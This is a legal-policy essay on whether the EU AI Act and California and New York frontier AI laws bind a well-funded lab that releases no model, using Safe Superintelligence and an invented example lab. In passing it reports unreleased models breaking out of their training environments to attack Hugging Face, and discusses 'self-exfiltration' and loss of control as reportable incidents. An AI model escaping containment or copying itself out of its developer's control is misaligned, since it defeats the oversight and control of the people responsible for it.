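# Do frontier AI laws reach a lab that releases no model and earns no revenue?

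## Labs without products, and what makes a law apply to them

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. The main examples are the EU AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act. A company under one of these laws may have to publish a safety plan, test whether its model could cause mass harm, or tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies these laws most obviously concern, sell access to their models to a great many people. A few laboratories instead raise money from investors, train models, keep them inside the company and sell nothing, at least for some years. The best known is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024.

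Whether a frontier AI law binds a lab without products depends mostly on the law's triggers, which are the facts that make a legal duty apply, such as a sale or a company reaching a certain size.

### What can trigger a duty

Duties under product law usually begin when the maker supplies the product to others, whether by selling it, giving it away or, with software, letting outsiders use it over the internet. The EU AI Act largely works this way, since most of its duties on model developers apply only once a model is on the EU market. Laws differ on whether giving an unreleased model to an outside safety tester counts as supply.

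California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million a year in gross revenue. This spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue doesn't measure anything about the model, and it is a poor measure of a lab funded by investment. Money that investors pay for new shares is capital, so a company can raise $5 billion in one deal and still report no revenue for the year. A legislature could count spending instead, either on research in general or on a single training run. Spending reflects what a lab does much more closely, but someone would have to decide which costs to include, such as salaries, failed runs, or chips that the lab will use for five years.

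Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California and New York call a general-purpose model a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above a lower threshold, 10^25. A compute threshold works for a lab without products because a model can cross it during training, before anyone has used the model. Before starting a training run, the developer also knows roughly how many operations it will take, though outsiders generally don't.

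A duty can also begin with an incident, such as the theft of a model or an injury that a model causes, even if the lab has no sales or revenue. By design, such a duty applies only after the incident, and it works only if the lab notices and discloses it.

Statutes combine these triggers. A law may cover developers based on compute but tie the timing of a particular duty to when they supply a model, so a lab with no product can be covered and still have few duties.

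Product law has sensible reasons to apply only once a product is supplied. A faulty kettle in the factory's test room endangers only the manufacturer's staff, whom workplace law already protects. It endangers the public once it reaches the shops, where an inspector can also buy one. A rule that applied earlier would burden every prototype that never goes on sale. This reasoning fits powerful AI models badly, because they can affect outsiders before release. A thief who copies a model's files has the whole model, without any restrictions the developer meant to put around it. The developer may also lose control of the model. *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva, describes unreleased models that broke out of their training environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI software.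 A lab can also set a model to work on building its successor, so that capabilities grow where outsiders cannot see. Discovery Loop, a start-up that the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean announced in August 2026, has already run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents worked on improving its models and infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google's former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. Release is still riskier than internal use, because it exposes a model to millions of users, some of them malicious. But at least one large developer treats the period before release as dangerous enough to stop work. OpenAI disclosed in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work.

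### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, about a month after leaving OpenAI. They planned to build a safe superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, without selling lesser products along the way. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product" and no distraction by "product cycles". It calls itself an American company and lists offices in Palo Alto, California, and Tel Aviv. It was unclear how investors would get their money back, as Hetzner (2024) noted at the launch. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. The company has roughly fifty staff.

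*When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, lists three SSI funding rounds totaling $8 billion: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. Other counts are lower, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives "more than $7 billion". The total is uncertain partly because neither company has disclosed the size of Nvidia's investment. The $5 billion figure comes from press reports, including eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026). Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) puts SSI's revenue at zero. One automatically generated company profile credits SSI with $1.2 million in revenue, but FutureSearch dismisses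 that figure as an invention, and it would in any case be far below any revenue threshold in these laws.

Nvidia gave SSI access to computers as well as money. In the joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said that its new Vera Rubin systems would let SSI increase its compute "by an order of magnitude". In its own post, which Dina quotes, SSI said this tenfold growth would take twelve months. Neither company said how much compute SSI was starting from.

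A month later it looked as if SSI might drop its no-products plan. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is one of the investors, had said that a model was coming in August. On 26 August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Baker expected a launch by early the following week. It also reported rumours that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model. As of 14 November, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), the company had put out no model, product, paper or public research demonstration in its 29 months of existence. No report of a release had appeared by 5 December 2026.

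SSI has released nothing to the public. It is unknown whether it has let outsiders try a model in private. Claims about testers rest on unnamed experts, which is not enough to settle this. The answer matters because a private trial by outsiders could count as supply under some laws.

No public estimate shows that SSI has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In the research group Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, the first above that threshold is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. But the dataset covers only models that developers have announced, so it would not include one that SSI trained without announcing it. Epoch AI also estimates how much computing capacity five companies use, but SSI is not among them.

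### Other labs that waited

In the last few years, well-funded AI start-ups have fairly often taken a long time to release a first model. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and the company raised $2 billion that July, as The Tribune reported. It released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, seventeen months after the founding (Ghaffary, 2026). Before then, it offered its first product, Tinker, which let researchers adapt existing models to their own purposes, as Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* explains. Reflection AI took longer. Founded in March 2024, it has raised about $4.6 billion and released its first open-weight model, which anyone can download, on 16 October 2026, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026).

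Labs like these will eventually release a model, and a law that applies only on release will then cover them. SSI might take much longer. FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that the company will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. That is one firm's forecast about a company that discloses almost nothing, so the number deserves little weight, but the scenario is plausible. But FutureSearch also notes that in late 2025 Sutskever acknowledged that even a "straight shot" at superintelligence could involve gradual deployment.

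### What 10^26 operations cost

A lab with no income can afford to cross the Californian line. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best. In a real training run perhaps 40% of that is useful work, or 4×10^14 operations a second. The rest is division:

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $140 million.

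The $2 per chip-hour is the weakest figure in this estimate because rental prices change. It can be checked against the price of leasing whole data centres, which FutureSearch puts at $10–15 million per megawatt per year. If an H100 with its share of cooling and networking draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a megawatt powers about 700 chips, at $1.60 to $2.40 per chip-hour. The run would then cost between $110 million and $170 million. That is about what Reflection AI pays to rent its computers for one month, which FutureSearch puts at $150 million.

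Buying the chips takes more money up front than renting them. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 delivers about 2.2×10^10 operations a second for each dollar of hardware, which implies around $45,000 per chip. A lab that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 of them, for $1.3 billion, and would still own them afterwards. These figures leave out staff, data, and the experiments and failed attempts that come before a final run. Even if those raised the rental bill tenfold, a lab with $7 billion could pay it.

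SSI could have done a run of 10^26 operations before the Nvidia deal, but it would have been a very large commitment. FutureSearch guesses that the company then had between 20 and 70 megawatts, which is 14,000 to 50,000 chips on the same assumptions as above. The run would have occupied all of them for two to seven months. SSI's statement in July 2026 that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (in the post that Dina quotes) suggests that it had not yet made that commitment. With ten times the capacity, the same run would take between six days and three weeks.

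Having the money does not mean that a lab has crossed the line, and Inkling is a useful warning here. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter in use (a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and for each token (a fragment of text or other data) in the training material. Inkling uses about 41 billion parameters at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives its training material as 45 trillion tokens. Multiplied out:

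6 × (4.1×10^10) × (4.5×10^13) ≈ 1.1×10^25 operations.

That is slightly above the EU's threshold and about a ninth of California's. Later rounds of training count toward the total, but they would have to use eight times that amount to bring Inkling up to 10^26. By this estimate, a lab with $2 billion and a year and a half of work behind it can release a large model and still not be a frontier developer in California.

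### The example lab

SSI discloses too little to serve as a test case, so an invented company, the example lab, takes its place. The example lab is based in California, and no other company controls it. It has raised $7 billion from investors and has no revenue. It has trained one general-purpose model, using 2×10^26 operations. Its 60 staff use the model to write code and help with research, and no one else has access to it, whether customer, investor or outside tester.

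The training run is twice the size of California's compute threshold so that small disputes about how to count operations cannot change the answer. By the calculation above, it would have cost about $280 million, or 4% of what the lab has raised. The absence of a parent company matters because California's revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a parent with large sales would put the lab over the $500 million threshold. In practice, the lab would earn interest on $7 billion in the bank. Even at 4% a year, that would be $280 million, which is below the threshold, so treating the lab's revenue as zero does not change the result.

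## The EU AI Act: when a model counts as placed on the market

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose AI models on "providers", and a company becomes a provider by supplying a model to the EU market. The example lab has supplied nothing to anyone, so these duties mostly seem not to apply to it. There is some doubt because a notice to the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fall due before a model exists, and because a lab might supply a model in small ways that it doesn't think of as a release.

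### From "provider" to "supply"

The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, gives three linked definitions. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market (Article 3(3)). Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time (Article 3(9)). Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity" (Article 3(10)).

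These definitions don't mention revenue, and supplying a model counts whether or not anyone pays for it. A start-up that gives its model away in Europe is therefore a provider. Even a company with billions in sales does not become a provider by developing a model it keeps to itself, at least under these definitions.

The words "commercial activity" probably don't help a lab that sells nothing. A footnote to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists academic groups and research non-profits as the non-commercial developers. The example lab is a company with investors, and if it let outsiders use its model, it would struggle to argue that this was not part of its business.

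The Commission doesn't read the definition of a provider as covering everyone who develops a model. Its basic example is someone who develops a model and also places it on the market. But the definition is clumsily written, and it could be read so that developing a model is enough and the words about the market apply only to a company that has someone else build its model. The example lab would then already be a provider. This would change little, because Article 2(1)(a) limits the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union".

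Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the rough test in the Commission's guidelines, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The example lab's model has 2,000 times that much training compute. But the definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If the example lab's use of its model counts as research and development, the model isn't a general-purpose AI model under the Act, however large it is. The exception may be narrower than this wording suggests, since *Recital 97*, an explanatory passage in the Act, limits it to models used solely for those purposes.

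The only location that matters is where the model is supplied. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers wherever they are established, so a company based in California is still covered if its model is on the EU market. An office in Paris would not by itself make the example lab a provider.

### What a provider has to do

All providers of general-purpose AI models have the duties in Article 53. Articles 52 and 55 add duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The example lab's model is at twenty times the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, so the lab would have all of these duties if it became a provider. The table lists each duty and the period the Commission's guidelines attach to it.

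| Duty | Article | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations | 52 | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, and give information to companies that build on the model | 53 | For each model placed on the market, with updates throughout its life |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 | Throughout the life of each relevant model |
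| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | For each model placed on the market |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | 55 | Continuously, throughout the model's life |
| Track and report serious incidents | 55 | When an incident occurs |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack | 55 | Throughout the model's life, where appropriate |

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it places a model on the market (Article 54). Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model has systemic risk.

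The duty to report serious incidents best fits the dangers of an unreleased model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, along with "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the developer's control. Either could happen at the example lab, but because the lab isn't a provider, the Act wouldn't require it to tell the AI Office. A theft probably wouldn't make the lab a provider, because if the thief put the files online for Europeans to download, the thief would be the one supplying the model.

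### A notice that can fall due before training

Article 52 is the provision most likely to apply to a lab that has released nothing, because its notification duty depends on training compute. A provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers set aside compute well in advance, so the Commission's guidelines call for an estimate of the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider should notify the Commission then.

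Suppose the example lab had decided on its run of 2×10^26 operations on 1 March, started training on 1 April and trained for 100 days at a steady rate. The model would have crossed 10^25 operations after five days, on about 6 April. The notice would have been due by 15 March, before the model existed. It would have been short, giving the estimate to two significant figures (2.0×10^26) and explaining how the lab had arrived at it.

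The Commission's guidelines also say that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", the main run that gives a model its general abilities. Anything the developer later makes from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Risk assessment has to continue throughout. Article 55 of the Act mentions risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its supply and use.

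There is a serious argument that the Act binds a large lab from the first day of training, whatever the lab plans to do with the model. The required notice can fall due before training starts, so the duty to give it can't depend on the model having already been supplied. If the legislators had wanted notice only of products, they could have set the deadline at release.

The argument conflicts with the rest of the Act. Article 52 makes the provider responsible for the notice, and someone who never supplies a model never becomes a provider. Article 2(8) also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model from the Act until the model reaches the market or, for a system, goes into service. Read literally, that exclusion would remove the early notice requirement even for OpenAI.

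The Commission avoids the conflict by looking at the developer's intent. In its questions and answers, it says the early duties apply to "models intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". In its guidelines, it expects notice from companies training a large model "with a view to placing" it on the market. Its separate answers to questions about the guidelines refer to notifying models "to be placed on the EU market". On this reading, a company that plans to sell in Europe has to give notice early because it is on its way to becoming a provider. A company that plans never to supply its model there has nothing to notify, and the Article 55 duties don't apply to it during training either.

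This is the better reading because it gives both Article 52 and Article 2(8) some effect, but it isn't secure. The words "with a view to" come from passages about companies that were in the middle of training when the rules took effect in August 2025, and the passages that explain the notice don't repeat them. The Commission had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found no significant explanation in the final text. The guidelines also don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

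A duty that depends on a company's intention is also hard to apply. SSI has promised "one product" eventually, without giving a date or a list of countries. If asked whether it is training its current model with a view to placing it on the EU market, SSI could reasonably answer that this model is a research step and that the product will be a later one. An outsider would find that hard to disprove, and the Act has no test for a company that hasn't decided.

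If the example lab decided next year to sell its existing model in Europe, the notice would presumably be due within two weeks of the decision, judging by the guidelines, which gave companies already training a model for the market two weeks from 2 August 2025. The lab would also have to document a training run that had finished long before. So a lab that might one day sell in Europe has a practical reason to keep good records now, even without a duty to do so.

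The Commission can also, on its own initiative, designate a model as having systemic risk. Designation adds duties for the provider of a general-purpose AI model, but it doesn't turn a company that has supplied nothing into a provider.

### Small acts of supply

The Commission's guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market. In eight, outsiders get access to the model on the EU market through a software library, an API (an interface that lets other people's programs use the model), a public download, a physical copy, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own computers, a chatbot on a website, or a mobile app. The ninth concerns certain uses by the developer itself. The Commission says each case needs its own assessment, so the answers below are more certain for some acts than for others.

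**A free demonstration open to EU users.** If the example lab put a chatbot on its website and people in the EU could use it, the lab would clearly have placed the model on the market, even if it charged nothing and called the page a research preview. Taking the page down a week later wouldn't undo that, because placing on the market happens once, when the model is first supplied. Blocking EU visitors from the start should avoid this outcome.

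The demonstration could also extend the Act's duties to a version of the model that the lab had not shown. Suppose the chatbot ran on a milder version of the lab's internal model, made by training that model a little further. The Commission's approach would treat the two versions as one model because they came from the same main training run. The duty to assess and reduce risks would then also cover the stronger version that only the staff use. To avoid this, a lab would be safer training a separate model for demonstrations in Europe.

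**Weights shared with a partner.** A model's weights are its trained parameters. Under the guidelines, a lab clearly places its model on the market, and becomes its provider, when it first hands the model to a partner on the EU market. Handing it to an American partner does not by itself place it on the EU market. But if that partner builds the model into a system and sells the system or puts it into service in the EU, the model counts as placed on the EU market, and the lab is normally its provider.

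The lab can protect itself by ruling out distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including as part of someone else's system. If the partner distributes or uses the model there anyway, the partner becomes the provider. One contract clause may therefore be enough for a lab with no European plans to avoid all of a provider's duties.

**A private trial for investors.** The guidelines don't mention investors. If the example lab's staff ran the model on a screen while a fund manager in Paris watched, it would be odd to call that supplying the model for use. Giving the fund's employees a login to use the model for a month would be much closer to the API example. Having few users wouldn't help the lab much, since putting a copy on a single customer's computers is enough to place a model on the market. The lab could reply that an investor checking on an investment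 is not a customer and that no "market" is involved. That argument is reasonable, but not safe enough for a lab that wants to be sure of staying outside the Act. The same trial for a fund in New York would raise no EU question unless people used the model in the EU.

**Access for outside researchers.** Whether this access counts as placing a model on the market probably depends on whose work the researchers are doing. If the lab hires a testing firm to look for dangerous abilities and report back, the firm is doing part of the lab's own testing, which Article 2(8) exempts until the model reaches the market. If the lab instead gives European academics free access for their own projects, that looks like supply for use, and the absence of a fee doesn't matter. California's definition of "deploy" expressly excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but the EU's definition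 of making available has no such exclusion. This could unfortunately discourage safety testing, because a cautious lawyer could advise the example lab to keep European safety testers away from its model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

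The fine for a provider of a general-purpose AI model can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The example lab has no sales, so its maximum would be €15 million. Counting its interest income as turnover would not change this, because 3% of $280 million is only $8.4 million. The percentage makes the fine serious for OpenAI or Google, but the example lab's maximum is well under 1% of the $7 billion it has raised.

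The Commission's other powers can be more intrusive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission's evaluators ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. All of these powers apply to providers. An order to keep a model off the market would in any case not affect the example lab, which isn't trying to place one there.

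The AI Office started using its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported formal requests to several companies after models had broken out of their test environments, and said that the Commission was building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

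So the Commission does investigate what happens inside a lab before release, at least when the lab already sells models in Europe. It is in a weaker legal position against a lab that doesn't, because its power to demand information about these duties covers providers of general-purpose AI models, and the example lab could respond to a request by saying it isn't one. To pursue the matter, the Commission would need some evidence that the lab had supplied a model in the EU or was preparing to.

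That evidence would most likely come from an insider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels for reports to the AI Office. The first, a general complaints tool, doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The second is for companies that have built on a provider's model, and the example lab has no such customers. The third lets engineers, contractors and other people with a professional connection to a provider report anonymously. An employee who knew of a secret trial in Paris could use the third channel.

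The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act did not close this gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the definitions of provider, supply and general-purpose AI model, Articles 51 to 55, or the fines in Article 101. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the territorial rule still covers providers that place general-purpose models on the market "in the Union". The amendments gave the AI Office more power over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, including a right to inspect business premises. That right covers only premises in the EU, and the example lab's are in California.

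## The EU AI Act: models used only by their developer

A model may count as placed on the market, and so fall under the EU AI Act, even if only its developer's staff ever use it. This could happen if the developer builds the model into its own AI system and uses that system in the EU. The argument depends mostly on Recital 97, and it is doubtful that an explanatory passage is enough to support it. The doubt doesn't matter for a lab that does all its work in California, but it could determine whether a lab with an office in Paris has to tell the AI Office about a stolen model.

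### Recital 97, step by step

The Act has separate rules for models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with whatever makes it usable, such as an interface, software tools and a computer to run it on. When the example lab's staff ask the model to write code, they are using a system the lab built around it.

Recital 97 covers a provider that integrates its own model into its own AI system. Once that system "is made available on the market or put into service" (as quoted in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines), the model also counts as placed on the market. The duties for models then apply alongside any duties for the system.

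The example lab doesn't make its system available to others, but putting a system into service covers more than that. Under Article 3(11), a company does this when it supplies the system for first use to a deployer (anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority) or for its own use in the Union. A developer can therefore put a system into service by starting to use it in the EU.

By this route, the example lab would have a model provider's duties only if all of the following were true:

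1. It has a general-purpose AI model. The model is easily large enough, though the Act's research exclusions may take it out again.
2. It has built the model into a system. It has, because the staff use the model through coding and research tools.
3. It has put that system into service in the EU. This depends on where people use it.
4. The recital's exception for internal processes doesn't apply.

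The recital uses the term "the provider" of a model, but a developer normally becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. Read literally, the recital would apply only to companies whose model was already on the market, and would add almost nothing. The drafters probably meant the developer.

### The exception for internal processes

The European Commission lists three conditions for the exception in its questions and answers. The developer must use the model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, the use must not affect people's rights, and the model must not be one with systemic risk.

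The example lab meets the first two conditions. It has no customers, so no product depends on the model, and writing code affects nobody's rights. It fails the third because its model is well above the systemic-risk threshold.

For the third condition, the Commission gives no reason beyond citing Recital 97. The likely reason is that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the dangers that "systemic risk" refers to. The Commission's examples are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models". A developer can lose control of a model that has no customers, and the first two conditions wouldn't cover this because they concern only customers and people whose rights the use affects.

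The Act lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines reject such arguments when they rest on safeguards, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep managing. Keeping a model in-house looks very much like a safeguard of this kind, so a lab would probably fail if it argued that its model poses no systemic risk because it is unreleased.

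The Commission has not been consistent about the third condition. The December 2024 version of its questions and answers already included the condition, but its July 2025 guidelines omit it. Under those guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines also omits the third condition. Under these later documents alone, the example lab's use of its model wouldn't count, in Paris or anywhere else.

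It seems more likely that the Commission was only giving examples than that it changed its mind, because in the guidelines it announces no change and tells readers to interpret the examples in line with Recital 97. Still, a lab could fairly point to the omission, since the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Even a model with systemic risk falls under the rule only if a system is in service in the EU. The third condition excludes such models from the exception, but it does not remove that requirement.

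### Apollo Research's argument for coverage

*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*, published in December 2025 by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a detailed legal case that the Act covers internal use. Pistillo reworked it into *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a chapter for a legal commentary. Both versions call the question open but favour coverage, and they identify four possible routes to it in Article 2, which sets the Act's scope.

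Apollo's first argument concerns providers that put AI systems into service. The definition of an AI system covers both internal and external systems, and a provider can put a system into service for its own use. A developer that opens an internal tool to staff in its European offices would therefore be covered. This is the best of the four arguments because it relies only on the Act's articles. However, Pistillo considers the meaning of "in the Union" unsettled, so a system that ran on servers in Ireland for staff in California would be a hard case.

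A more ambitious argument relies on the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation. The AI Act never defines "in the course of a commercial activity", a phrase in its definition of placing on the market. The deforestation regulation does define it, and includes use in a company's own business. On that definition, a lab that used its own model for its own work might be placing it on the market. Pistillo admits that this strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and would leave very little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. A simpler objection is that placing on the market requires supply, however broadly commercial activity is defined, and a lab that uses its own model has supplied it to nobody. The drafters mentioned own use in the definition of putting into service but not in the definition of placing on the market.

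Article 2 also covers deployers located in the EU, regardless of where the system was developed. There is a persuasive argument that a foreign lab is a deployer there if engineers in its European office use a coding agent that colleagues built overseas.

The last route concerns companies outside the EU whose systems produce output that someone uses inside it. Suppose a lab runs a research system only in California and sends the results to colleagues in Europe, who use them. Apollo argues that the Act could apply even though nobody in Europe used the system itself. The Act's text supports this, since "output" includes content, predictions and recommendations.

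Three of these four arguments establish only that the Act covers the lab's *system*. The European Commission explains that the rules for systems depend on what people use the system for, while the rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the use. A tool that writes code and helps with research is unlikely to fall into the high-risk categories, so the lab would have few duties as the system's provider or deployer. The duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents come from the rules for models.

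### "Putting into service" is a term for systems

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for general-purpose AI models it mentions only placing on the market. On a plain reading, then, a company does not bring its own model under the Act by starting to use it internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, likewise treats the Act as regulating only models on the EU market.

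Apollo finds the objection unpersuasive, mainly because labs use their models as parts of systems. A file of weights can do very little by itself. To automate research, a model needs computers, access to the company's code, and tools for running experiments, and once it has those it is part of a system. If the lab puts that system into service in the EU, Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. Only a model that nobody had built into a system would stay outside the Act. Pistillo speculates that the legislators saw no need to write "putting into service" for models, because putting a system into service would already cover the model inside it.

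This reply is right about the facts, and the example lab could hardly deny that its staff use a system, but its legal argument depends entirely on the recital.

Pistillo also replies that the narrow reading would distort enforcement, because the Act would apply to an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not to one built on a powerful general model. This would happen only if excluding the model also excluded the system around it, and nothing in Article 2(1)(a) requires that. The system rules would apply to both systems. The powerful model would escape only the extra duties for models, and legislators may have chosen that result. Pistillo notes that another legal commentary describes the model duties as a "light" version of the ones for systems.

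### How much a recital can do

Recitals explain why a law exists and how its drafters understood it. In Case C-215/88, which Pistillo cites, the Court of Justice held that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule". The judgment is also a standard authority for the principle that a recital cannot itself be a legal rule. If no article makes a lab a provider, Recital 97 can't do so alone.

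Pistillo applies that limit strictly elsewhere in the chapter. Recital 109 appears to excuse anyone who develops *or* uses a model for scientific research, which is more generous than the article on the subject. Pistillo rejects that reading, citing seven judgments for the rule that a recital can't depart from the law's provisions. A lab could cite the same judgments against Recital 97.

Whether they would help depends on whether Recital 97 explains the definition of placing on the market or adds to it. The Commission would argue that it explains the definition, since supplying a model "for use" is a loose phrase. It would add that an exception for harmless internal processes would be pointless if internal use could never count as placing on the market, so the legislators evidently thought that it sometimes did. The lab would argue that the recital adds a new case, because nobody can supply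 a thing to themselves, and that a company facing a fine is entitled to rely on what the articles say.

I expect a court to accept the recital most readily where a product depends on the model, since the model then affects a market. A lab with no customers is the hardest case for the Commission, because the lab has offered nothing for sale. The lab probably has the better argument in that case, but the point is far from settled.

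### The research exclusions

A lab that sells nothing could also argue that everything it does is research. The Act has two exclusions for research, and Apollo reads both narrowly.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research stresses that "sole" means research must be the only purpose of both training and using the model. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a system is in service. The Act defines neither term, so Apollo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research is done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve a substance, and may be done in a pilot plant or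 in full production.

Applying this to AI gives a test of scale and purpose. Apollo's examples of scientific work include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, and a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies. Work that makes models more capable, or makes better use of the chips that train them, would be product-oriented.

The example lab would do badly on this test. A $280 million training run is not laboratory scale, and the staff use the model to help with further AI research, which presumably includes building a stronger model. But a chemicals regulation is weak evidence of what legislators meant in a law about AI. Pistillo concedes that the scale test is debatable, since the Large Hadron Collider is plainly science and about 3,000 people signed the paper announcing the Higgs boson. The purpose test is also unclear,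 because a discovery about how networks learn may be used to build the next model.

The lab could also object that research can't be product-oriented without a product. SSI would find this harder to argue than most labs would, because it plans to make a product. A lab that had bound itself never to sell anything would have a much better argument.

The Article 2(8) exclusion for early research and testing covers work done *on* a model. Apollo interprets the exclusion as ending when the model is first deployed, even internally. Recital 25 supports this interpretation for systems, because the Act applies in full once a company puts the resulting system into service.

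Labs start using a model before they finish developing it. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, several versions of which were in "provisional internal use" while late-stage training continued. Apollo leaves open which activities count as development. The example lab could describe its staff's use of the model as a test. That would be believable for a few weeks, but hard to believe after staff had relied on the model daily for a year.

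The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model separately excludes research models, which makes the argument circular. Recital 97 would treat the lab's model as placed on the market, but the recital concerns general-purpose AI models, and the lab can say that its model isn't one yet. The Act does not settle which step comes first.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out ways for providers to meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Its safety and security chapter deals with internal use more directly than the Act does. According to Pistillo, the glossary defines use of a model as use by the signatory or by others. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

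Measure 7.1 requires a signatory to write a report covering how it has used its model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The report must also describe the versions on the market or in use and how their risks and safeguards differ, so a company that kept a more dangerous version for its own researchers would have to explain the difference.

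The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

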